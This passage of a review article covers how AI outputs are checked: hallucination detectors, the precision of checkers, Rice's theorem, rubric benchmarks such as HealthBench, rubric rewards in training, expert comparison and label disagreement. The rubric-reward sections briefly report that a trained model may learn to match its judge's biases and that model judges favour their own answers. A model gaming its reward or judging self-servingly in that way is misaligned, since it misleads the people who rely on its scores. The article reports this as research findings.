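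A different kind of checker did much worse outside the data it was built on. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied detectors that look for signs of a false statement in the numbers a model computes internally while it writes, rather than in the text. The usual score for such detectors, AUC, is the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen hallucinated answer above a randomly chosen faithful one, so guessing gets 0.5.

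ReDeEP, a leading hallucination detector, scored 0.73 on a dataset that mixes three tasks: answering questions, summarizing, and turning structured data into text. On the separate tasks it scored only 0.64, 0.58 and 0.40. The overall score was higher than the score on any single task because 86% of the data-to-text answers contained hallucinations, compared with about half of the other answers. A detector could therefore score well by recognizing the task. Dubanowska and colleagues checked this with a rule that labels every data-to-text answer a hallucination and every other answer faithful, and it scored 0.71. They also tested five detectors developed on this dataset on a different set of questions, and all scored between 0.48 and 0.55.

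These results don't directly apply to judges that read the text of an answer, because those judges can use its meaning. But any checker tested on a mix of domains can benefit from the same shortcut. If 90% of a model's geography answers and 20% of its legal answers are correct, a checker that accepts every geography answer and rejects every legal one will look accurate without checking any of them.

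The benchmarks for text-reading checkers also leave out much of what a general checker would need to handle. Liu and colleagues excluded proofs, open-ended questions, and numerical answers with no clear tolerance from theirs. The other two benchmarks cover mathematics, science and general questions with reference answers. A checker's 90% score on these benchmarks is therefore no evidence that it can judge legal advice.

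### When most answers are wrong

Even an accurate checker can be misleading if correct answers are rare. Suppose a model attempts 1,000 hard problems and gets 10% of them right, and the checker correctly classifies 95% of the right answers and 95% of the wrong ones.

- Of the 100 correct answers, it accepts 95.
- Of the 900 incorrect answers, it accepts 45.

It accepts 140 answers in total, and only 95 of them, or 68%, are correct. In general, if p is the share of all answers that are correct, s the share of correct answers that the checker accepts, and f the share of incorrect answers that it accepts, then:

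share of accepted answers that are correct = s·p / (s·p + f·(1 − p))

With the same checker, the result is 95% if half of all answers are correct and 16% if one in a hundred is.

Reducing f helps more than accepting more correct answers. If the checker in the example accepted all 100 correct answers, the share of accepted answers that are correct would rise only from 68% to 69%. To raise it to 95%, the checker would have to accept about 0.6% of the incorrect answers instead of 5%.

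Published tests mostly use more balanced samples. The rates reported in *VeriCUA* suggest that about 46% of its phone tasks had succeeded, and that 91% of the attempts its system accepted were real successes. If only 10% had succeeded, the same error rates would lower that 91% to 56%, and the plain model judge's figure would fall from 79% to 33%. The Universal Verifier for agents is more promising because it accepted only about 1% of failures on one dataset. At a 10% success rate, 85% of the attempts it accepted would be correct even if it missed half of the successes. But with 140 tasks, a 1% rate comes from one or two mistakes, so the true rate could easily be several times higher.

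Some evidence suggests that judges tend to be too lenient. When people labelled the answers that Liu and colleagues' models had disagreed about, they found most of them incorrect. Judges can also accept empty answers. Errors like these can distort studies of a model's confidence.

A second checker would help a great deal if its mistakes were independent of the first one's. In the example, 98% of the answers both accepted would then be correct. But two language models with similar training may share many of their mistakes. Li and colleagues recommend using a general model to find candidates and a specialized checker to filter them. Where the domain has an oracle that works in a completely different way, such as running the code, it is probably a better second check than either of these.

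### What Rice's theorem rules out

Some people object to general checkers on mathematical grounds. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice proved that if some programs compute functions with a given property and others don't, no program can decide, for every program, whether that program's function has the property. Sorting every list correctly is one such property. So if a general checker must judge any program, it cannot be perfect.

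A perfect checker for sorting programs cannot exist. Suppose one did. Take any program P and any input x, and write a new program that runs P on x, ignores the result, and then sorts its list correctly. The new program sorts correctly if P eventually stops on x, and never starts sorting if P runs forever. Checking the new program would therefore show whether P stops on x, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine this in every case.

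The theorem is correct, but it is a weak argument against a useful checker. It rules out a checker that always answers correctly for every possible program, but not one that sometimes declines to answer, as VeriCUA does, or occasionally makes mistakes. It also doesn't show how common the impossible cases are among the programs people actually write. Daniel Richardson's theorem about formulas is similar, yet computer algebra systems are useful. Karbasi and colleagues' impossibility result also concerns a detector that must succeed in every possible case.

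Many outputs are outside the theorem's scope. Deciding whether "sodium chloride" matches "NaCl" does not involve predicting the behavior of a program, and neither does checking a finished proof in Lean. Even for programs, requiring a proof of correctness along with the code avoids the problem, because the checker then only has to check the proof.

Rice's theorem applies to domain-specific checkers too. For example, a test suite cannot detect every faulty sorting program. The theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer many narrow checkers to one general checker.

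### What would vindicate a general checker

A convincing test would fix one checker and one prompt in advance, then use them in domains for which nobody had trained or adjusted the checker. The labels would come from the best authority in each domain, such as Lean's kernel for proofs, official pages for voting deadlines, and several specialists for clinical advice. The answers should come from models newer than the checker, since those may make mistakes that were absent from its training data. Evaluators could test judging without a reference by using questions whose answers became known only after the checker's training ended, such as questions about the results of new experiments.

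The general checker would have to do about as well as the best practical check in each domain separately. For formal proofs, it could run Lean instead of trying to match Lean's kernel by reading them. The harder requirement is a low rate of accepting wrong answers. If 10% of answers are correct and users want 95% of the accepted ones to be right, a checker that accepts 95% of correct answers can accept at most about one in 180 wrong answers. To show this with 95% confidence, it would have to reject about 540 wrong answers in a row in each domain, which is more than many existing tests contain.

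## The case for expert-written criteria and layered checks

A general checker has to identify what a good answer contains and then check whether a particular answer contains it. Some researchers have experts in each domain write a rubric, a list of criteria with points attached, and use a general language model to check whether an answer meets each criterion. The model then needs less knowledge of its own.

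There is some evidence that the split helps. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) gave three model judges of different strength 490 pairs of medical answers, one correct and one containing a false claim. With one generic rubric for every question, stronger judges scored the correct answer higher much more often than weaker ones did. The gap narrowed when the rubrics included criteria that named specific medical facts. Removing those criteria raised the share of tied scores on the hardest pairs from 3.6% to 39%.

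### HealthBench

The best-known benchmark of this kind is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025. It contains 5,000 health conversations, each ending with a user message that the model under test must answer. According to Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, the documentation for an open-source version, 262 physicians from 60 countries worked on the benchmark. They wrote 48,562 criteria, or about ten per conversation.

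A criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, positive for things a good reply should contain and negative for errors and dangers. In examples from *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026), a reply earns 7 points if it says that antibiotics don't treat viral infections, and loses 8 if it recommends a double dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, after a missed dose.

The score for one reply is:

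score = points for all the criteria it meets / total of the positive points available

Suppose someone asks how to stop a nosebleed. The reply is to lean forward and pinch the soft part of the nose, and to tilt the head back if that doesn't work.

| Criterion | Points | Met? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tells the person to lean forward and pinch the soft part of the nose | +10 | Yes |
| Explains when to get medical help | +5 | No |
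| Tells the person to tilt their head back | −8 | Yes |

The reply scores (10 − 8) / (10 + 5) = 2/15, or 0.13. Without the bad advice it would score 0.67, and with only the bad advice it would score −0.53. A model's overall score is the average over all conversations, with anything below zero counted as zero.

The judge receives one criterion at a time. According to its instructions, which *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) reproduces, a good reply should not meet a criterion with negative points. To meet a criterion with several parts, a reply must satisfy all of them, but it doesn't need to include every example the criterion lists.

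Physicians wrote most of the criteria for one specific conversation each, but 34 criteria describe important behaviors that recur across conversations and on which physicians strongly agreed. At least one of these consensus criteria applies to 3,671 of the conversations, and evaluators can report a separate score for these criteria.

HealthBench scores measure more than correctness. By Inspect Evals' count, 33% of the criteria concern accuracy, 39% concern completeness, and the rest cover qualities such as clear wording and asking for missing information. Agnoli and colleagues submitted 3,611 HealthBench questions to Google in September 2026 and scored the AI-written summaries that appeared above the search results. The summaries earned 38.2% of all available points, but 54.2% of the accuracy points and 21.6% of the completeness points, so much of the loss came from omissions.

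### How well a model applies the criteria

OpenAI used GPT-4.1 as the judge and tested it by comparing its verdicts with physicians' verdicts on the same replies and criteria. Agnoli and colleagues repeated the test on 3,000 of these examples. They measured agreement with macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for "met" and "not met" so that a judge can't do well just by favoring the more common verdict. GPT-4.1 agreed with the physicians slightly more (0.707) than the physicians agreed with one another (0.681).

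Neither figure is high. A newer study, *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026), used a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench. Pairs of physicians judged whether replies met each criterion and agreed on 75.6% of 911 items, with a kappa of 0.51. The researchers then settled the disagreements and compared nine judge configurations with the settled labels. The best reached a kappa of 0.70.

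This doesn't show that the judge was better than a physician. Suppose each physician gives the settled verdict 86% of the time and their mistakes are independent. Two physicians will then agree only 76% of the time, because 0.86² + 0.14² is about 0.76. A judge as good as one physician would match the settled verdict 86% of the time, so it would seem better than the physicians.

The test supports the idea that criteria reduce how much a judge has to know. The best judge was Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small open model, which did as well as Claude Opus 5.5 and better than GPT-6.1-Sol.

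The choice of judge can still change scores. Inspect Evals found that three judges did not differ significantly in how well they agreed with physicians. But when it reran OpenAI's o3 on 250 of the conversations with a cheaper judge, o3 scored 0.505, compared with 0.60 in OpenAI's own results. Differences in the sample or settings may explain part of that gap.

### Results and successors

Physicians who wrote replies without AI scored 0.13 on HealthBench. OpenAI's models of April 2025 scored 0.49, and physicians who could use those models' replies scored 0.48, so their changes did not improve the replies by this measure. Doctors don't usually write chat-style replies to medical questions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. A short reply also misses many of the completeness criteria, even if a patient would find it sufficient.

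In April 2026 OpenAI followed with HealthBench Professional, which is based on clinicians' conversations with chatbots. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that ChatGPT for Clinicians, which runs GPT-5.4, scored 59.0 out of 100, while physicians with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7. GPT-5.4 on its own scored 48.1. About a third of the examples come from doctors deliberately looking for the models' weaknesses. According to the benchmark tracker LLM Reference, the standard score is adjusted for length, which makes it harder to gain points by writing more.

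Other groups have written rubrics for Chinese patients, traditional Japanese medicine and stroke care. Hisada and colleagues instead adapted 79 HealthBench conversations to Japan, with 1,022 criteria. Of the 18 models they tested, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored highest at 0.627, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 at 0.613. These scores aren't comparable with those from the original benchmark, because physicians also repaired faulty criteria.

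For comparison, the researchers also scored the models with a plain machine translation of the same conversations and criteria. One conversation about chest pain came from Brazil, and its most important criterion required the reply to give a Brazilian emergency number. None of the 54 Japanese replies met it. After physicians changed the number to 119, the correct one for Japan, 48 of the same replies did. One unchanged reply by Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.51 on the translated rubric and 0.84 on the adapted one.

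The ranking of the 18 models stayed much the same because errors of this kind affected all of them. The translation may therefore have been adequate for finding the best model, but not for judging whether a reply is safe for a Japanese patient.

### Criteria as rewards in training

Rubrics can also supply the reward in reinforcement learning, including for questions that no program can check. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, tried this on about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions:

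1. A strong model reads a question and its reference answer, and writes a list of criteria labelled essential, important, optional or pitfall.
2. The small model in training writes 16 answers to the question.
3. A model judge decides which criteria each answer meets, and a formula turns its verdicts into a reward.
4. Training makes answers with higher rewards more likely.

The formula is the weighted share of criteria met:

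reward = (w₁c₁ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + … + wₖ)

Here c is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't, and w is the criterion's weight: 1.0 for essential, 0.7 for important, 0.3 for optional and 0.9 for pitfalls. Pitfalls are worded positively, such as "avoids misinformation", so no weight is negative. If the only criterion is whether the answer matches a reference, the formula gives the ordinary reward used in mathematics.

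In a second version, the judge reads the whole list and gives one mark from 1 to 10. This version did somewhat better overall than adding up the weights. The table shows how models trained with such marks scored on 1,000 HealthBench conversations kept out of training.

| What the judge had when it gave the reward | Score after training |
| --- | --- |
| Only the question and answer | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
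| Criteria that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Criteria that physicians wrote | 34.8% |
| Criteria that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

In the main experiments, the same small model, GPT-4o mini, assigned the rewards and scored the results, so some of the gain may come from learning to match that judge's biases. However, training on criteria also improved accuracy on multiple-choice science questions, where a judge's biases hardly matter.

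The last two rows suggest that experts may not need to write the criteria themselves, and that it may be enough to have a model turn a good reference answer into a list. But the model can also add criteria that no expert supplied. In one published example, the reference answer is a single sentence stating that boric acid dissolves better in ethanol than in benzene. The model wrote seven criteria for it, mostly about things the sentence doesn't mention. One gives credit for explaining the effect of "immulcifiers", a word from the question that is probably a misspelling of "emulsifiers".

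Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026), in *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, argue for having people write the criteria. They work at Surge AI, a company that sells expert-labelled data, so they have an interest in the conclusion. They cite a study in which judges were about 27 percentage points more accurate with criteria written by people than with criteria written by models. Their own advice to writers is practical:

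- Make each criterion the smallest *meaningful* unit. If the right answer is "Tuesday at 3 p.m.", separate criteria for the day and the hour would give half credit to someone who turns up on the wrong day.
- Write down what the user wants before writing any criteria. Someone who asks for help with their Spanish while summarizing a Spanish article on economics doesn't need a list of beginners' words.
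- Test each criterion on the judge. The writer grades a sample answer by hand and checks that the judge agrees, then edits the answer so that the right verdict changes and checks that the judge's verdict changes too.

The last step revealed unexpected problems. For example, one criterion required a poem to avoid alliteration, and the judge flagged "his heart", so the criterion's writer had to specify what counts as alliteration in poetry.

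Mehta and colleagues trained a small model on about 900 tasks, each with 10 to 40 expert-written criteria about following complicated instructions. The share of criteria it met on new tasks rose from 57.9% to 73.4%, about the same as a model 60 times its size without this training. It also improved by 8 and 10 points on two benchmarks by other groups. These figures come from a single training run. A larger model trained on expert criteria went from solving 25.4% to 36.8% of new tasks in a simulated company where agents do office work.

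They also report how often a model meets *every* criterion for a task, which gives a very different impression. In June 2026 the best model on their public benchmark met every criterion on 40.4% of tasks. If a model's failures are independent and it meets each criterion 95% of the time, it will meet all 20 criteria for a task only about 36% of the time.

### Weights and disagreements

One objection to rubrics is that the point values are arbitrary. The 8-point penalty for advising someone to tilt their head back during a nosebleed isn't based on any measurement of harm. If the penalty were 4, the reply in the example would score 0.40 instead of 0.13.

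The exact weights given to criteria seem to matter little on average. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the importance labels from their criteria, the trained model scored 38.8%, compared with 37.2% with the labels. The Japanese specialists were free to change HealthBench's points and did so for only 14 of about a thousand criteria, though they may have been reluctant to overrule existing values.

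Even if the effect on average scores is small, a single dangerous answer can still score well. If a rubric offers 60 positive points, a reply that earns all of them and also meets a −10 criterion for a potentially fatal mistake scores 0.83. A larger penalty could still be outweighed in a rubric with more positive points. A better solution is to make some criteria requirements for passing and use points only for the rest.

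Another objection is that the people who write criteria disagree. Hisada and colleagues found an original HealthBench rubric that gave 7 points for stopping a medication and deducted 10 for the same thing, apparently because different physicians had written the two criteria. Another rubric deducted 8 points for correct first-aid instructions. More than a third of the problems they fixed during quality control came from the original criteria and were unrelated to Japan or translation.

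The usual reply is that such mistakes are visible. Reviewers can find and repair a contradiction between two written criteria, but when two physicians apply conflicting unwritten standards, their disagreement looks like noise. After the repairs, two reviewing physicians accepted 93.6% of the criteria unchanged, although this is less impressive because a specialist had already reviewed every one. Scoring only the consensus criteria also reduces disagreement, but it leaves out most of what the physicians thought was important about each case.

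### What the criteria leave out

The most damaging objection is that experts write the criteria before they see the answer, so they can't anticipate everything that might be wrong with it. Farrow and colleagues tested this by having o3 answer questions from three medical benchmarks, then having another model insert a single error into each answer and leave the rest alone. The errors were of 13 types, including wrong doses, invented studies and missing safety advice. The researchers then scored both versions with the benchmark's own rubric.

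Ties were the most common result. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 means the original always scores higher, with ties counted as half, the result was 0.60 on HealthBench and close to 0.5 on HealthBench Professional, which has far fewer criteria per question. In one example, making a dose a hundred times too large left the score essentially unchanged.

Most of the planted errors were serious. Twelve clinical reviewers looked at 117 of the altered answers, with two reviewers per answer, and in 80.3% of reviews they said the error would change the diagnosis or treatment. Wrong doses were among the errors that the reviewers were surest about and that the rubrics caught least often. This makes sense because a criterion can require the right drug, but no one can list every wrong dose of every drug a model might mention.

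Adding criteria for known types of error helps the judge catch them. With a criterion about invented evidence, the judge caught 90.6% of the invented studies, and with one about wrong treatments, it caught 61.8% of the wrong treatments. But it also rejected real studies as invented, especially ones published after its training ended.

The gap also affects training. When a model is trained on rewards from a rubric, errors that no criterion covers don't lower its reward. Farrow and colleagues cite earlier work in which training on such rewards made answers more complete but less factual.

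### Letting experts see the finished work

One way to avoid this problem is to have experts judge the whole answer without a fixed list. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) did this for OpenAI in *GDPval*, using tasks from 44 occupations, such as legal memos, engineering designs and nursing notes. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks and produced finished work for each, which took about seven hours. Other professionals in the same occupation then compared the unlabelled human and model work and explained their preferences.

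The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.1, did as well as or better than the human in 47.6% of comparisons. That model is now well over a year old, so the agreement between the judges is of more lasting interest. Patwardhan and colleagues counted a preference for the model's work as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a preference for the human's work as 0, and defined agreement between two judgments as:

agreement = 1 − |first score − second score|

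Two experts get 0 for agreement if they preferred different pieces of work, and half credit if one called a tie and the other had a preference. By this measure, the experts agreed with one another 70.8% of the time, and a model judge based on GPT-5 agreed with them 65.7% of the time.

The five-point difference is larger than it looks because the measure isn't corrected for chance. Two people who picked win, tie or loss at random, with equal probability, would get 56%. The model judge also agreed less with the experts when it judged work by OpenAI's stronger models. Patwardhan and colleagues note that models often favor their own answers, and they still recommend human experts.

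The comparisons were also not perfectly blind, because Claude often wrote in the first person and Grok occasionally called itself Grok. Preferring one piece of work doesn't establish that either is correct. Each comparison took an expert more than an hour, which is far too long for checking a chatbot's daily answers.

### Checking in layers

If experts are the best check on unexpected errors but are too expensive to use everywhere, it makes sense to use them last. Cheap mechanical checks come first, then a check on whether evidence supports each claim, and finally expert review for questions of interpretation and decisions with serious consequences.

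One of the Google summaries that Agnoli and colleagues studied shows how this would work. A parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head, and the summary contained advice, with citations, to keep the child awake.

| Layer | Question | Result for "keep the child awake" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mechanical | Does the claim have a citation, and do the cited pages open? | Pass |
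| Evidence | Does any cited page give this advice? | Fail |
| Expert | Is it good advice for this child? | A clinician has to decide |

The mechanical layer would have passed this claim, but it would catch many others. Of all statements in the summaries, 20.8% were factual claims with no citation, which a program can find with almost no effort.

For the evidence layer, Agnoli and colleagues used HallOumi, a model trained to decide whether a document supports a statement. It agreed with human coders on 81 of 100 statements. In 16 of the 19 disagreements, it rejected a statement the coders considered supported, so most of its errors send extra statements to the next layer. After correcting for its errors, the researchers estimated that the cited pages supported only 56.7% of the statements that cited them.

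A claim that fails the evidence layer can still be true, because it may just have the wrong page attached to it. The page itself can also be wrong. Agnoli and colleagues found no relationship between how well a summary's citations supported it and how accurate it was by the physicians' criteria. A clinician would want to know the child's age, how hard the bump was and whether there has been any vomiting or confusion, and might tell the parent to worry about something other than sleep.

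An evidence check can also search beyond the cited pages. Farrow and colleagues tried this on 380 pairs of answers where the rubric had missed the planted error. Their program broke each answer into claims, searched for evidence for each, and flagged the claims that the evidence didn't support. It picked out the planted error as a claim to check in 88.7% of cases and flagged it in 87.5% of those, so it caught about 78% of the missed errors. However, it also flagged at least one claim in 55.3% of the original answers, and nobody checked whether those flags were right.

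Suppose that 50 of 1,000 answers contain an error of this kind, and that all the flags on the other 950 are false alarms. The search would flag about 39 of the 50 errors, along with 525 of the other answers. Clinicians would then have to read 564 answers to find 39 errors, and they would miss the other 11. This is a modest saving over reading all 1,000. If some of the flags on the original answers were correct, the search was more useful than this.

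Searching for evidence can't replace the rubric, because it only examines what an answer says. Every claim in a reply about chest pain may be well supported even if the reply never mentions calling an ambulance. A criterion that requires this advice will catch the omission. The two checks catch different mistakes. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes a similar result in training, where combining rubric rewards with automatically checkable ones did better than using either alone.

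Putting expert review last saves money only if most answers never reach it, but some answers need expert review even if they pass every earlier check. A wrong dose can pass the mechanical checks and the rubric, and the evidence check may miss it too. A hospital with little clinician time might therefore have its clinicians review every answer that recommends a dose, whatever the earlier checks found, and only a random sample of answers about booking appointments.

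## The case for keeping more than one correct answer

Two HealthBench criteria gave opposite scores to the same advice about stopping a medication, and the team that adapted the benchmark to Japan treated the conflict as a mistake to fix. It may well have been a mistake, but if both physicians had good reasons for their criteria, deleting one would conceal a real difference in medical opinion. Some researchers think evaluators routinely conceal such differences when they collect several people's labels for an item and keep only the most common one as the reference answer. Their view, called perspectivism, is that a single reference answer misstates the facts when competent people disagree for good reasons.

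### From crowd truth to label variation

In *Truth Is a Lie*, Aroyo and Welty (2015) had people label the relation between two medical terms in a sentence. In one sentence, patients with severe kidney failure who received gadolinium agents, which make scans clearer, showed signs of the disease nephrogenic systemic fibrosis. Some annotators chose "cause" and others chose "side effect". By the official definitions, a cause had to be sufficient to produce the disease, while a side effect only had to be possible. The sentence doesn't show which applies, and most experts couldn't tell either. Aroyo and Welty therefore record how many people chose each label, an approach they call "crowd truth".

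They argue that longer guidelines, the usual remedy for disagreement among annotators, can produce agreement on bad labels. One project told annotators to assume that geographic relations never change. A sentence about Monica Lewinsky coming "here" to escape the chaos in the capital therefore counted as placing her in the capital.

Aroyo and Welty also claim that "outside mathematics, truth is entirely relative". Munir, Kapania and colleagues (2026) reviewed research on data labelling from 2020 to 2025 and similarly traced the reliance on a single ground truth to a "positivistic fallacy". The gadolinium example supports a weaker claim. Whether gadolinium can cause the disease does not depend on anyone's opinion, and the annotators could reasonably differ only about which label fitted the sentence.

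*The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) defends a more moderate version, accepting that some questions, such as "What is the capital of Italy?", have a single right answer. Plank uses "human label variation" for differences between plausible labels, which excludes slips of attention. Plank avoids "disagreement" because it implies that the views can't all be right. For example, if a friend asks whether everything is OK and the reply is "I'm just mad at my agent", an annotator could reasonably take that as a yes or a no.

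*Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (Cabitza, Campagner and Basile, 2021) distinguishes weak and strong perspectivism. In the weak form, researchers collect many labels for each item but may still combine them into one reference answer. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) defines the strong form as also requiring the model's output to reflect the different perspectives. Plank criticizes the many papers that train models on all annotators' labels but score them against the majority label.

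### Scoring against the distribution of labels

Suppose 100 people judge whether a chatbot's joke is offensive, and 60 say yes. A majority vote would record "offensive" and discard the other 40 labels. An evaluator who wants to keep them can proceed as follows:

1. Store all 100 labels, with a code for each annotator.
2. Convert them into shares, here 0.6 and 0.4.
3. Have each system predict the shares instead of a single label.
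4. Measure the distance |p − q|, where p is the share of people who said "offensive" and q is the share that the system predicted.

| System | Predicted split | Matches the majority? | Distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 100/0 | Yes | 0.40 |
| B | 60/40 | Yes | 0.00 |
| C | 45/55 | No | 0.15 |

Systems A and B have the same accuracy, but only B shows that people disagree about the joke. System C misidentifies the majority answer but is closer to the human split than A is.

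*Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) averages this distance over many items. It also checks whether the variance, p(1 − p), of the human labels correlates with that of the predictions. This tests whether a model can identify the items that divide people. Comparing variances can't replace the distance, because an 80/20 split and a 20/80 split have the same variance.

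Both measures need many annotators. If an evaluator recruits only five people from a population that splits 60 to 40, the minority view will win the vote 32% of the time. Even system B would then differ from the recorded labels by about 0.17 on average. In Aroyo and Welty's experiments, the pattern of labels stabilized at about 15 people per sentence.

### Letting one person accept several answers

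A 60/40 split can also arise when nobody disagrees. Every annotator might think that both "offensive" and "not offensive" are reasonable, and pick one only because the form requires it. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls it "rating indeterminacy" when a rater could consider more than one rating correct. The paper proposes letting raters mark every option they find reasonable, and calls the marked options a response set.

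The difference can change a decision. Suppose 30% of the 40 people who said "not offensive" would also have accepted "offensive". Then 72 of the 100 people find "offensive" reasonable, not just the 60 who chose it. A filter meant to remove anything that at least 70% of people could reasonably call offensive should remove the joke, but it would keep the joke if it counted only the forced choices.

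Keeping each person's set of answers is important because totals can hide disagreement. Aroyo and Welty also let annotators mark several relations, but they score each relation from the totals, dividing its votes by the square root of the sum of the squared vote counts. If ten people mark both "cause" and "side effect", each relation scores 0.71. If five people mark only the first and five only the second, the scores are the same, although the first group agrees completely and the second is evenly divided.

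Model judges face the same forced choice and may resolve it differently from people. Guerdan and colleagues had judges rate the fluency of summaries and estimated how often a judge that gave the negative rating would also have accepted the positive one. The estimates ranged from 10% to 53% across judges. A judge can therefore match people's forced choices well but differ from them in which ratings it would accept.

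Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial models as judges on 11 rating tasks. Judges chosen for best matching people's forced choices performed up to 31% worse than judges chosen by response sets when used to filter outputs or to estimate how many have a given property. The 31% is a worst case, so it does not show how often the standard method of choosing by forced choices fails. The human response sets were also simulated, because the existing datasets contained only forced choices.

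The easiest fix is to add a clearly defined "maybe" option for raters who accept both answers. For existing data, Guerdan and colleagues suggest collecting both kinds of rating on a small sample. In their simulations, using 100 such pairs to correct the rest worked almost as well as having complete data.

### Reporting results by person or group

Suppose half of the 100 people who judged the joke live in one country and half in another, and 90% of the first group and 30% of the second found it offensive. System B's prediction of 60% matches the overall rate exactly but is off by 30 percentage points for each group. Reporting the two groups separately would reveal these errors.

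Groups can also be defined by opinion rather than demographics. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) examines whether systems that predict individual annotators' labels are biased against people with unusual opinions. Such a bias is easy to miss because a system can predict these people's labels badly and still score well on average.

The most thorough approach is to train a separate model for each annotator, but *Designing NLP Systems That Adapt to Diverse Worldviews* (2024) points out that few datasets record who gave which label. Keeping each annotator's labels separate need not make predictions worse. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) describes earlier work on hate speech and emotion in which models that did this matched or beat models trained on combined labels.

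### Can models predict how people will divide?

If language models could predict the distribution of human answers, evaluators would need far fewer annotators. Ni and colleagues tested this in June 2025 on hate speech, emotions in online posts and preferences between chatbot replies, using models of five sizes. They compared ordinary chat models, both with and without step-by-step reasoning, to DeepSeek-R1 models, whose training had rewarded right answers to problems with one checkable solution. They also varied whether the prompt included examples and how the model expressed its prediction, for 60 set-ups in total.

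On items that closely divided people, the R1 models came closer to the human split in only 18% of 50 matched comparisons. Reasoning itself doesn't seem to be the cause, because it helped the ordinary models in 70% of comparisons. Ni and colleagues read 40 cases in which an R1 model and its ordinary counterpart gave different predictions. In 85% of them, the R1 model predicted as if everyone would apply the labelling guidelines the same way.

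On the divided items, every type of language model did worse on average than a constant answer of "50/50" would have. Ni and colleagues chose these items so that the minority label got between a third and a half of the votes, which means that "50/50" is never off by more than 0.17. The average distance for each type of language model was between 0.19 and 0.29, which suggests that the models predicted much more agreement than there was. ModernBERT, a small model that the researchers trained on thousands of human labels, did better than 0.17 on four of the five datasets.

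The R1 models are now old, but a study from April 2026 also found large gaps. In *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used 2,000 Reddit comments, each labeled by three to five people choosing from 28 categories. They asked each of four models to label every comment 40 times, then compared the human and model distributions using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. By this measure, system A's prediction about the joke would be 0.24 from the human labels.

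The four models averaged between 0.45 and 0.59, while a small model trained on the same kind of data averaged 0.30. Across comments, the variation in the four models' labels correlated only weakly with the variation in people's labels, with a rank correlation of 0.20 to 0.24, compared with 0.47 for the trained model. The four models did best on emotions with telltale words, such as gratitude, and much worse on ones that depend on context, such as realization. Adjusting their predictions to fit a sample of human labels narrowed the gap by 12% to 14% for three of them but slightly widened it for the fourth.

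These figures probably understate what the best current models can do, because all four models were small and Inoshita and colleagues asked each one repeatedly for its own labels. A model can give the same label every time and still predict that other people would disagree. When Ni and colleagues asked directly what percentage of people would choose a label, the prediction was closer on divided items in 98% of comparisons.

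### CoVal

A distribution shows how people's answers differ but not why. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI project, collected both choices and reasons from about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Each participant saw up to 20 prompts, such as whether a universal basic income would help the US economy, and ranked four replies to each. Participants then rated six criteria from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this) and could add their own.

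After cleaning, the dataset had 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria. The full version keeps conflicting criteria. For example, for a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion requires relevant Islamic context and another allows religious commentary only if the user requests it. The core version keeps up to four highly rated criteria per prompt that are meant to be compatible.

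In the full version, each criterion that a reply meets contributes:

average rating × (number of people who rated it)^¼

The total is then divided by the highest achievable score. A criterion that 16 people rated 6 on average contributes 6 × 2 = 12. A criterion that a single participant wrote and rated 10 contributes 10, so one person's strong preference can count for nearly as much as a moderate preference shared by 16 people.

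To test the scores, Hitzig and colleagues had 982 people, some new to the project, rank three replies to each selected prompt. People preferred the higher-scoring reply a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This result is better than it sounds because disagreement between people limits how well any ranking can do. If they split 60 to 40 on every pair of replies, no single ranking can match more than 60% of their choices.

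The scores predicted the crowd's combined ranking better, ordering 75% of pairs correctly with the full version and 76% with the core version. These figures may overstate the method's accuracy, since one of the three replies was a rewrite designed to meet the criteria. On the original replies, the figures were only 61% and 58%, even though the people who ranked those replies had also supplied the criteria.

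Choosing compatible criteria can also hide disagreement again. In one prompt, a parent wants help talking to a child about "our beliefs on being gay". The core criteria require the reply to be neutral and free of personal opinions, but also to affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. Some religious parents would not consider that neutral. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the core version often reflects their participants' dominant views.

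### Decisions, prejudice and the choice of annotators

A moderator has to either keep or delete a joke that 60 out of 100 people labelled offensive, and many other uses of a verdict also need a single answer. Perspectivists can reply that this doesn't justify choosing the same answer for everyone in advance. Guerdan and colleagues treat the cut-off as a policy decision. A children's site might delete jokes that at least 30% of people find offensive, while a comedy forum might delete only those that at least 80% do. Both can use the same 100 labels, but if they were given only the reference answer "offensive", the forum would delete a joke that its own policy allows.

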